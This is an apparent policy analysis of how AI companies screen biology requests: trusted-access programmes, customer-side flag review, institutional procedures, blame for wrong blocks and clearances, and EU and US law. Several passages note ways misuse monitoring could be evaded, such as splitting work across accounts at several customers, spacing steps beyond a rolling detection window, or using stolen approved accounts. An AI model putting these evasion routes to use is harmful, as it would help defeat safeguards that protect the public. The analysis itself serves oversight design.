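| Who can apply | Life scientists, with US organisations first | Organisations whose mission includes the research | Organisations with business contracts, and laboratories at US universities |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | General-purpose models for approved biology work | Specialised models in two tiers |
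| What stays restricted | Everything covered by the other safeguards | Uses outside the approved application | Products for outside customers, and the Research tier for Discovery users |

Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's help page gives the number of applicants, the share approved or the usual waiting time. An outsider therefore can't tell whether either programme reaches most of the scientists whose work the classifiers block.

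Anthropic has published more about its programme for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives test results for the first two. The company ran ten simulated cyber operations five times each without special access and at each of these two levels. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the first level, they interrupted 46 and the other four succeeded. At the second, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. A similar test on tasks that vaccine developers do would let biologists see how much an approval would help them before they apply.

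### Who gets left out and who gets in

Independent researchers have trouble qualifying for any programme that requires an institutional affiliation. The lowest level of Anthropic's cyber programme admits some individuals who have a record of reporting software vulnerabilities, and a biology programme could accept a publication record. But an independent biologist may have no biosafety officer to notice a change in the work. A university or shared laboratory could sponsor such researchers and take on that role.

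A start-up with five employees can't meaningfully separate its staff's duties. OpenAI's terms also require the firm to cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses its credentials in breach of the rules, a risk that a large drug company can absorb more easily. Providers could ask less of small firms that want only literature reviews and data analysis, and keep the expensive controls for the most capable models.

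Geographical limits may matter more than paperwork for scientists in poorer countries. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is for laboratories at US universities. Anthropic said in September that it was coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to international partners. Opening applications to everyone wouldn't be enough. DNA suppliers have found that legitimate researchers in some regions lack the email addresses and paperwork reviewers expect. Regional public health bodies or research funders that know the laboratories could vouch for these researchers.

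Some researchers may not know that they can apply for trusted access. On OpenAI's community forum, replies in the thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* pointed the user to the trusted access form. One thread can't show how common this is, but adding an application link to the block notice would take almost no work.

Vetting may also let in the wrong people. It can confirm that an applicant is a working scientist, but a dangerous insider is one too. Anthropic described the people in its published misuse cases as working scientists. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that those findings met some scepticism, but even if some of the scientists were innocent, their credentials could not have proved it. Limiting access to approved projects helps, because a malaria researcher who starts asking about orthopoxviruses then stands out. This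 requires knowing what her project is, and her employer knows that better than the AI company does.

Someone who steals an approved account bypasses the vetting. In a hypothetical programme with 200 organisations and 50 approved users in each, if thieves took over one account in 1,000 every year, ten outsiders a year would get the looser safeguards. Access can also spread by accident. OpenAI warns administrators on its help page that a user can still have a permission that is switched off in one role if another role grants it. The customer can limit the damage by removing unused accounts and giving access only to people who need it, but somebody also has to watch for unusual activity.

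### Sending flags to the customer

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that gives the customer the job of reviewing flags. Its 30-day retention of conversations had put off many businesses, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the alternative:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys.
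2. Anthropic's automated system analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities or the use of stolen credentials.
3. Flags go to the customer's staff, who decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to review them.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a scientist whose questions the classifier blocks still needs trusted access.

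Customers gain privacy when their own staff do the review. A hospital or law firm may have to follow strict rules about who can read its records, and its own reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. A biosafety officer can also look up the laboratory's approved project, speak to the scientist and check whether the equipment for a worrying experiment is in the building, whereas an Anthropic reviewer would have only the conversation.

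But the customer may not want to find misuse. A company that has spent millions on a project has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a flag. If the organisation itself runs a weapons programme, the flag goes to people who already know about it. If the platform behind the chikungunya grant application had qualified for EFS, its operators would have received the warnings about their own users. The system therefore depends on how Anthropic checks which organisations may join. The *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* request form says Anthropic will confirm each applicant's eligibility but does not explain how.

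Anthropic's announcement also doesn't mention any duty to report confirmed misuse to Anthropic. OpenAI's biology terms are stricter on this point, with a 24-hour deadline.

Customers' expertise will vary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that the alert queue is "now yours to staff". Many of the partners Anthropic names are banks, payment firms and software companies, and one of them, FIS, says its flags will go to its security team. Such a team should recognise a stolen password but would probably struggle to tell vaccine design from harmful biological work.

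Even a biology company may get little practice at reviewing flags. Suppose it employs 500 biologists who each ask 50 questions a week, with the same error rates and base rate as the invented chatbot. After the second automated check, it would receive two or three flags a week, of which about one a year would be right. A firm with 20 biologists would receive about five flags a year and a correct one roughly every 22 years. The smaller firm would do better to agree in advance on an outside specialist to call, and to practise with invented cases.

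The third risk is that nobody sees the whole pattern of an attacker's activity. An attacker with accounts at four companies could do a quarter of the work at each, and each company's reviewers might see nothing worth reporting. Anthropic says its detection correlates activity across sessions and accounts, but it doesn't say whether this extends across customers. Anthropic may also learn less about its classifier's mistakes, because the customers now find out which flags were wrong.

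OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, sends its warnings to OpenAI instead. OpenAI previewed it on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or have OpenAI store it encrypted with keys they control. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the software sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. OpenAI could therefore notice similar signals from several customers, but its staff couldn't read the conversations to check for false alarms. Anthropic's customers can read conversations, but only their own. A provider could combine the two approaches by sending the full flag to the customer and keeping only a label for the kind of activity involved.

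Outsiders can't yet assess either system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the software has to read the data even if no employee does. It adds that neither company had explained how this works, disclosed its criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't say how long its rolling window is. An attacker who waited long enough between steps could keep them from appearing in the same window.

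Both companies announced their systems at an early stage. OpenAI was testing its version with a few customers in August and planned a wider rollout and a technical paper for September. Anthropic promised to release EFS in phases from the autumn, and EFS was still in private beta in November. Until it arrives, eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's page on the model lists no such exception for life scientists. A drug company that wants to use Mythos for confidential research may therefore have to let Anthropic hold the data, at least for a while.

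### Handling a flag inside an institution

Suppose a research institute receives a flag about a doctoral student who works on antivenoms. Over three weeks her account has asked increasingly detailed questions about toxins. The table gives one way to handle the case, with suggested time limits.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Compliance officer | Checks the login records for signs of theft and suspends the account if they look suspicious | Same day |
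| Comparison | Biosafety officer | Compares the questions with the laboratory's approved work | Same day |
| Explanation | Principal investigator | Explains in writing what the questions were for | Two days |
| Expert review | Biosafety committee or dual-use review body | Assesses any planned experiment that goes beyond the approved work | One week |
| Decision | A senior officer from outside the laboratory | Closes the case, asks for a revised project, restricts access or reports misuse | One day |
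| Record and reply | Compliance officer | Files the reasons and tells the provider the outcome | Same day |

Most cases should end with the comparison. If the institute has approved a project on these toxins and the student's questions fit it, the biosafety officer can recommend closing the case without asking anyone to explain. Like any reviewer, she should write down her own view before she sees how the provider categorized the flag.

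The principal investigator usually understands the science best, but has grants and publications at stake and may have told the student to ask the questions. The investigator should therefore supply evidence and leave the decision to someone else. If the flag might concern the investigator, the compliance officer should bypass them and consult an independent expert.

A committee that meets once a month can't act within 24 hours, so under terms like OpenAI's, the compliance officer needs the authority to notify the provider before the committee has discussed the case. The institute should also decide in advance when a flag becomes a suspicion. For example, a flag could become a suspicion if, at the end of the first day, the login records look wrong or the biosafety officer can't match the questions to approved work. Without such a rule, staff may report every flag or wait until they are certain.

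#### Where the committees' powers end

A biosafety committee may have no formal power over the student's questions. The main US rules are the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA and RNA that people have recombined or made. Under the 2024 version, institutions that receive NIH money for such research must have a committee review it. The committee assesses the experiments' risks, containment level and facilities, and the training of the staff. Many institutions also ask their committees to review other work with pathogens.

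A question to a chatbot isn't an experiment, so it concerns the committee only when it shows that the laboratory is doing, or plans to do, something the committee hasn't approved. A private firm without NIH funding may not need a committee.

A dual-use review body asks whether someone could misuse a project's results, which can be a problem even when the laboratory is safe. The US policy published in May 2024 covered federally funded research that involved particular pathogens and toxins and could reasonably produce certain worrying results. Principal investigators assessed their own projects first, and an institutional body then reviewed the ones that seemed to qualify. The May 2025 executive order that reopened the DNA screening framework also required officials to revise or replace this policy, so an institution should check its funder's current rules before deciding where to send a case.

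Many worrying conversations can fall outside both bodies' jurisdiction. A scientist might ask about a pathogen her laboratory doesn't hold, design a protein on a computer with no plan to make it, or pursue an idea unrelated to any funded project. The institute still has to deal with the flag, so it needs a written policy that gives a small group authority over AI use. Committee members can advise this group on the science even when their committee has no jurisdiction.

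#### The record and the reply

The record should show what triggered the flag, who read the conversations, what each person concluded and the reasons for the final decision. It may contain an unproven suspicion about a named student, so few people should have access to it, and a cleared case should stay out of the student's personnel file. The institute should still keep the record long enough to link it to a later flag on the same account.

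In a short reply to the provider, the institution could report whether the flag was right, wrong or still unresolved, or whether someone had stolen the account, and name the broad topic without revealing unpublished research. If 30 institutions report that questions about antivenom keep causing false alarms, the provider can correct the rule for everyone. Anthropic's announcement describes how flags reach the customer but not how the customer can reply, so an institution that wants a way to reply should ask for one in its contract.

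A provider can't trust these replies on their own, because the institution may be protecting a valuable scientist or its own reputation. As a check, an outside biologist with clearance to read the institution's records could re-examine a random sample of closed cases each year. At an institution with only five flags a year, the biologist could review all of them.

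## Assigning responsibility for wrong blocks and wrong clearances

By the time an institution closes a flag, at least half a dozen people have influenced the outcome, and some of them never saw the case. If the outcome is wrong, each of them can blame someone else. A fair investigator would ask what each person controlled, what they knew at the time, and whether they could have prevented the error by choosing differently.

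| Who | What they controlled | What they didn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's builder | The rules, the training data and the tests before release | How others use the score |
| Whoever set the threshold | The balance between wrong blocks and wrong clearances | How well the classifier separates the two kinds of request |
| Reviewer | The judgement on one case | The length of the queue and what the screen shows |
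| Reviewer's employer | Staffing, time per case, targets and authority to overrule | Which requests users send |
| Customer's institution | Who gets an account, which projects it approves and how it handles flags sent to it | The provider's rules and threshold |
| Researcher | What she asks and whether she describes her work honestly | How the classifier reads her words |
| Regulator | Which errors companies must measure, report or pay for | The outcome of a particular case |

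One company may fill the first four rows, but a DNA supplier that buys screening software may set the threshold on a classifier it didn't build.

The reviewer controls less than her role suggests. In the staffing example, a first reviewer who sees one dangerous case a week and misses one in five will dismiss about nine in a working year. If one of those cases leads to an attack, the dismissal alone is weak evidence that she was careless, because her managers accepted that error rate when they designed the process. Poor results on planted cases, or a log showing that she never opened the conversation, would be better evidence.

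A threshold that produces 100,000 wrong flags a week is a policy, and the person who approved it should sign a short memo. The memo should give the expected number of each kind of error, how harmful one kind is assumed to be relative to the other, and a date for reconsidering the threshold. Without a memo, the reviewer may be the only person named in the file.

### Why blame lands on the reviewer

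In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named the problem of a person with limited control over an automated system taking the blame when the system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators wrongly shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators had acted on wrong information, because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

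Another is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and an automatic braking feature that might have stopped the car was switched off. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

A biosafety officer who receives flags from an AI company could end up in the same position. She didn't write the rules and may not know the threshold, but she signs the decision to close the case.

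Elish herself supplies one of several replies to her argument. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden, well-publicised accident. They also need an operator who seems to have had a chance to intervene, as a reviewer who pressed "dismiss" would.

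Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, so the victims of a reviewer's mistake would normally sue the company, and the reviewer is more likely to lose her job than to pay damages. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the public dispute was about OpenAI's criteria for calling the police, and the staff who had reviewed the account stayed anonymous.

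Operators are sometimes at fault. There were concerns that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone, and a reviewer who closes cases without reading them can't blame a bad screen layout. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning to investigators to look beyond the last person who handled the case.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to requiring human oversight at all. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. Requiring it anyway makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and moves responsibility from the leaders who bought the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

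Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". An AI company would shift responsibility in the same way if it advertised a highly accurate classifier, then answered complaints by saying that people review its flags.

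Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This proposal fits the evidence on reviewers well, because an organisation would have to test its reviewers before relying on them.

Green recommends leaving a decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy enough for the stakes. Many biology flags fit that description. A biosafety committee with 40 proposals a year could easily follow his advice. For a public chatbot, following it would mean closing the service's biology functions or answering everything unscreened, because no staff could read 10 million queries a week.

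A welfare agency can disclose its algorithm's rules with little danger, but a company that published the detailed rules of its biology classifier could help attackers. The company could still publish its rates of wrong blocks and wrong clearances, the name of the executive who accepted those rates, and the results of its reviewers' tests.

Green also uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces its output. He accepts that better design could improve this oversight, for example by having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But he doubts that would be enough, partly because effective reviewers would make it harder to argue against using a harmful system at all. This worry is stronger for predictive policing, which many people want to ban, than for screening out help with biological weapons, where critics mostly object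 to the errors.

### What a blocked researcher can demand

When a company wrongly blocks a researcher's request, she needs to know that it was blocked and why. She then needs someone to reconsider the decision and correct any record that marks her as suspicious. How much of this she gets depends mostly on whether the company blocked an answer or closed her account.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a ruling on a single blocked answer, but both let users appeal decisions about their accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to log in and fill out an appeal form. Organisations that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review by pressing a button, and users who object to a warning can send an email. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notices of warnings, suspensions and closures, which should also give the reason. It warns that a review may not restore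 the account. Neither company's help page sets a deadline for the reply or promises a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. Anthropic says replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch.

Few appeals against bans succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals for the first half of 2025. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans for the second half. *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, quotes Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the same period.

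| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Successful appeals per 100 appeals | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Successful appeals per 100 bans | 0.14 | 0.12 |

These figures cover bans for every reason, including spam and use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how biologists fare. They also don't show how many bans were wrong, because more than 94% of banned users may never have appealed. If the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as appeals succeeded, about 47,000 of the second half's bans would have been mistakes. The true number could be much lower, because innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than spammers, or higher if the appeal reviewers are too ready to uphold bans.

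#### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires some online services to give a user reasons when they restrict her because her content is illegal or breaks their terms. Under Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the provider must tell her what it decided, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule she broke and how she can challenge the decision. The explanation must be specific enough to let her make that challenge.

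It isn't clear that a chatbot's provider owes her any of this. Article 17 applies to "hosting services", which store information that users provide. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and also called it a "hybrid service" (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). The DSA doesn't specify whether search engines are hosting services.

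*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines are hosting services under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A search engine stores users' queries to personalise its results, and the DSA often treats search engines and online platforms together. Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category, which suggests that they belong in an existing one. On this view, ChatGPT is a hosting service on two grounds, because it stores both prompts and the custom versions that users build. Legal scholars have not settled the question. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the act's three main categories.

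The designation also rests on ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function can work without searching the web and that its status under the DSA remains unsettled. The designation therefore more clearly covers a biologist who asks ChatGPT to find papers than one who asks it to plan an experiment, even if the same classifier blocks both.

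If a court did treat the chatbot as a hosting service, Article 17 would clearly cover a closed account. Whether it covers a single blocked answer is less certain, because the company withholds the model's text and leaves the user's text alone. The user would have to argue that the company had suspended the service "in part" because of what she wrote.

The DSA's stronger right belongs to users of online platforms, who can file an internal complaint that qualified staff supervise and software alone can't decide. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2020) reproduces the definition of a platform as a hosting service that also disseminates information to the public, and a private conversation about virology doesn't do that.

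The designation may help researchers as a group more than any individual researcher. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and public security, which could include wrong blocks and wrong clearances. It will also be audited independently, and approved outside researchers will be able to request data about these risks. Auditors or researchers could then ask how often OpenAI's reviewers overrule its biology classifier, a figure the company doesn't publish. These extra duties don't apply to smaller chatbots, though Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the company already treats some of its services as subject to the act.

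### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect her "similarly significantly". A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or she has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

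A company might try to avoid Article 22 by saying its classifier only advises. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a similar argument in a case about credit scores. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

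In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency's production of a score was itself an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in whether the applicant got credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also found that any other reading would leave a gap, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency wouldn't have to explain it if only the lender counted as making a decision.

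*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores to others. The ruling's reach is uncertain because "almost all" sets no numerical threshold, and Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

For biological screening, the ruling means that a vendor can't make its output advisory just by calling it advisory in a contract. Suppose a DNA supplier buys software that rates customers, and the supplier refuses 98 of every 100 people the software flags. The vendor's rating probably determines the result, so the vendor may owe those people an explanation and a way to contest it. If the supplier's staff clear 94 of every 100, the rating only starts an inquiry. The share of flagged people whom the supplier refuses is therefore legal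 evidence as well as a sign of how well its reviewers work.

A very accurate classifier would also produce a high share, so the organisation needs evidence that its reviewers looked at the cases and could have decided otherwise. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that adding a token human step doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22.

The article protects individuals, so a biotechnology company can't invoke it when a supplier refuses an order. The decision must also have a significant effect. Closing an account that a scientist needs for her work might qualify, and so might a refusal that marks her as a possible weapons maker. Receiving one answer from a weaker model almost certainly wouldn't.

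Where Article 22 applies, the scientist can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company will worry that a full answer would help attackers. In a 2025 case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that the person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used her data. The court didn't require the company to disclose the algorithm, but a company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh that claim. A screener could probably tell a scientist that it flagged her for an unverified address and a sequence from a regulated virus, while keeping its threshold secret.

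She can also ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data. This matters after a successful appeal because an old flag may otherwise count against her next time. The company should mark the flag as mistaken, remove it from any risk score and tell everyone it shared the suspicion with.

### What follows a wrong clearance

People harmed by a wrong clearance usually have no contract with the company and never used its product. They may not know that a classifier was involved. Their main remedy is a negligence claim. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury.

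In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for reasonable care that closely resembles the one for setting a threshold. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. For the flag with a 0.0095% chance of being right, the burden of review is equivalent to 0.25 wrong blocks, including the reviewer's own wrong blocks. If a wrong clearance is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, review avoids an expected harm equivalent to 0.76 wrong blocks, so a company that let the request through unreviewed was negligent under Hand's test. If a wrong clearance is only 1,000 times as bad, review avoids just 0.076, and the company acted reasonably.

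Expert witnesses could defend either ratio, so a court would look closely at what the company itself believed. The threshold memo could hurt the company by showing that managers expected and accepted a certain number of dangerous answers, but it is also the best proof that they weighed the danger at all. A company that skips the memo for fear of lawsuits will leave its reviewers to explain the decision.

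Causation may be an even bigger obstacle. An attacker's deliberate crime comes between the chatbot's answer and the injury, and the company will argue that he could have found the information elsewhere. No court appears to have decided a claim over a chatbot's help with a biological attack.

Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. American courts are still working out whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot, without deciding whether the claim was justified.

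The EU has settled more of this in Directive 2024/2853, which explicitly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury and damage to private property. The maker can't reduce what it owes them because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses.

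The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the meaning of "product", so a company could argue that its model only supplied information. A victim would reply that the defective product was the safeguard, but she would also have to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. No court has said how many dangerous requests a biology classifier may miss. The directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so it doesn't help a scientist whose work is delayed by a wrong block.

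#### Reporting to governments

Liability works only after someone is hurt, so lawmakers have added duties to report. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. For biological misuse, harm generally counts only if it is a catastrophe, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A dangerous answer that harms nobody falls outside that definition. The act makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an independent audit.

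New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, so the reporting threshold is far lower than California's. The act's voluntary code of practice lists chemical and biological risks among those that providers should assess.

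#### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, migration, education, employment and credit, but doesn't mention screening for biological misuse. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot's biology classifier, and it very probably doesn't apply to a DNA supplier's either.

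An employer might accidentally bring a classifier within the act. The act's high-risk list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. If a drug company used biology flags to judge its scientists' conduct, a lawyer could argue that the system had become high-risk. In July 2026, legislators delayed the duties for high-risk systems, so the question won't become pressing for a while.

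| Rule | Applies from | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | A person can contest a significant automated decision |
| DSA, general duties | February 2024 | Reasons for restrictions, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Risk assessment and reports of serious incidents |
| California's frontier AI act | January 2026 | Reports of catastrophic harm |
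| EU product liability directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injury from defective software |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| DSA, extra duties for ChatGPT | January 2027 | Risk assessment, audits and data for researchers |
| AI Act, high-risk systems on the list | 2 December 2027 | Human oversight, probably not of biology classifiers |
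| AI Act, high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The same |

As of November 2026, only the first four rows applied. Duties to screen DNA orders are additional and fall mostly on the supplier.

### A wrong block, followed to the end

A hypothetical virologist at a Portuguese university pays for her own chatbot subscription. In February 2027 she asks three questions in one week about a vaccine strain. The classifier scores them at 0.83, 0.86 and 0.91, all above its threshold of 0.80, and blocks them. A reviewer confirms the third flag after 25 seconds, and an automatic rule suspends any account with three flags. The only reason the notice gives is that she broke the usage policy. She appeals, and 19 days later a second reviewer reads the whole conversation, looks up her laboratory and restores the account, but she has already missed a grant deadline.

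The first reviewer seems to be the culprit. The records show more:

- The company had lowered the threshold from 0.90 two months earlier. At the old setting, only one of her questions would have produced a flag.
- The reviewer's screen showed the flagged message and the classifier's category but not the conversation or the user's university address.
- Whoever wrote the suspension rule had treated three flags as a pattern of behaviour, although all three came from one experiment and one misreading of it.
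- The team had upheld 98% of third flags that quarter.

The executive who approved the suspension rule bears the most responsibility, because the rule turned one mistake into a ban. The manager who designed the screen comes next. The reviewer should have asked for more information, but she made her poor decision using inadequate materials, and judging by the 98%, her colleagues probably did the same. The person who lowered the threshold may have done nothing wrong if the memo shows a good reason.

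The virologist can argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that the score decided her case and the human step was a formality. The company will answer that a person confirmed the flag and that it needs automated screening to perform its contract with her. Even if the contract argument succeeds, the company must let her contest the decision, which the appeal allowed her to do. If the chatbot is a hosting service, the vague notice breached Article 17 of the DSA. She could claim compensation under the GDPR only for damage caused by a GDPR breach, and she would struggle to prove that she would otherwise have won the grant.

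If the company had blocked her three answers but left the account open, she might have lost nearly as much working time. But the effect of each block would probably have been too small for Article 22 to apply, the DSA might not have applied either, and the company's own procedure would have offered her a feedback button. The law gives users the least protection when individual answers are blocked, which is the most common kind of wrong block.

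### A wrong clearance, followed to the end

Next, suppose a research institute in the EU uses a model released in January 2027. The institute's own staff review the classifier's flags, as in the systems that AI companies are now building for business customers. In March a technician asks a question about a toxin. The classifier scores it 0.76, and the model answers. A week later he asks another, which scores 0.88. The classifier blocks it and sends the institute a flag. An analyst on the security team checks whether someone has stolen his account, finds nothing unusual and closes the case. In November the technician poisons two colleagues, who survive with lasting injuries. The police find the first answer among his papers.

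The technician is to blame for the crime. Of the others, the analyst was closest to the failure, but her instructions were to look for stolen accounts, and she did that correctly. The institute's managers had sent biology flags to people with no training in biology and had given them no way to refer the flags to the biosafety officer.

According to the AI company's records, a manager had raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 in February after complaints about wrong blocks. The classifier would have stopped the first question at the old setting. She wrote in her memo that the share of planted requests caught in a test fell from 94% to 88%, and that she accepted the change because it halved the number of wrong blocks. Her decision may have been reasonable, but she made it, and the company should answer for it before it blames the analyst.

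The injured colleagues may have a claim against the institute, although some countries replace such claims with a workplace compensation scheme. They can use the new product liability rules against the AI company, since the model came out after 9 December 2026. They would have to prove that the safeguard was defective and that the technician couldn't have made the toxin without the model's answer.

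The colleagues may also lack the evidence to connect their injuries to the February change. The company deleted the first conversation after 30 days because nothing had flagged it. The printed answer survives, but it doesn't show the score, threshold or classifier version they need.

No report would go to California, because two injuries are far too few to require one. In the EU, the company would have to report serious harm to health once it learned of a link to its model. But in this example, the company's contract doesn't require the institute to tell it. The institute may prefer to keep quiet, and the police may not think to call an AI company. The engineers could keep the same threshold for years without learning that it had let through a request that led to injuries.

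### The minimum record

Both investigations depended on details that a company could easily fail to keep. For every case in which a person makes a decision, the record should contain at least the following:

| What to record | What it can settle later |
|---|---|
| Version of the classifier and of its rules | Which system produced the score |
| Score and threshold | Whether the request would have passed at another setting |
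| Action taken, and whether a person approved it | Whether the output was binding |
| What the reviewer saw, and in what order | Whether she had the evidence to decide correctly |
| Her judgement before and after seeing the score | Whether the classifier changed her mind |
| Reasons, with the passages she relied on | Whether the evidence she cites exists |
| Times at which she opened and closed the case | Whether she could have read it |
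| Any override, by whom and on what authority | Who made the final decision |
| Notice sent to the user and the result of any appeal | Whether she could challenge the decision |

The threshold memos belong in a separate file because each one affects millions of cases. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a good template for the notice, even where the article doesn't apply, because a company that has kept this record can fill in most of the template's headings automatically.

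Storing the scores and versions for all 10 million weekly queries of the invented chatbot would be cheap, since at 200 bytes each they would take up about two gigabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem. At 100,000 wrong flags a week, a complete archive with names would falsely mark more than five million queries as suspicious each year. A thief, an employer or a hostile government could read it as a list of people who might be making biological weapons.

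Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully and accurately, which requires keeping records. But it must also collect no more personal data than it needs and keep nothing that identifies people for longer than necessary. Homeland Security Newswire recommends extensive logging for AI agents in biology, with limited retention and controls on who can open the logs.

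A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different things for different lengths of time:

- For requests that pass, it can delete the text after 30 days and keep the score, threshold and version under a random case number, which it also prints on the user's copy of the answer.
- For flags that a second automated check releases, it can do the same and remove the link to the account, once it no longer needs that link to detect repeated attempts.
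- For cases that a person decides, it can keep the full record until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed. DNA suppliers already keep theirs for three to eight years.

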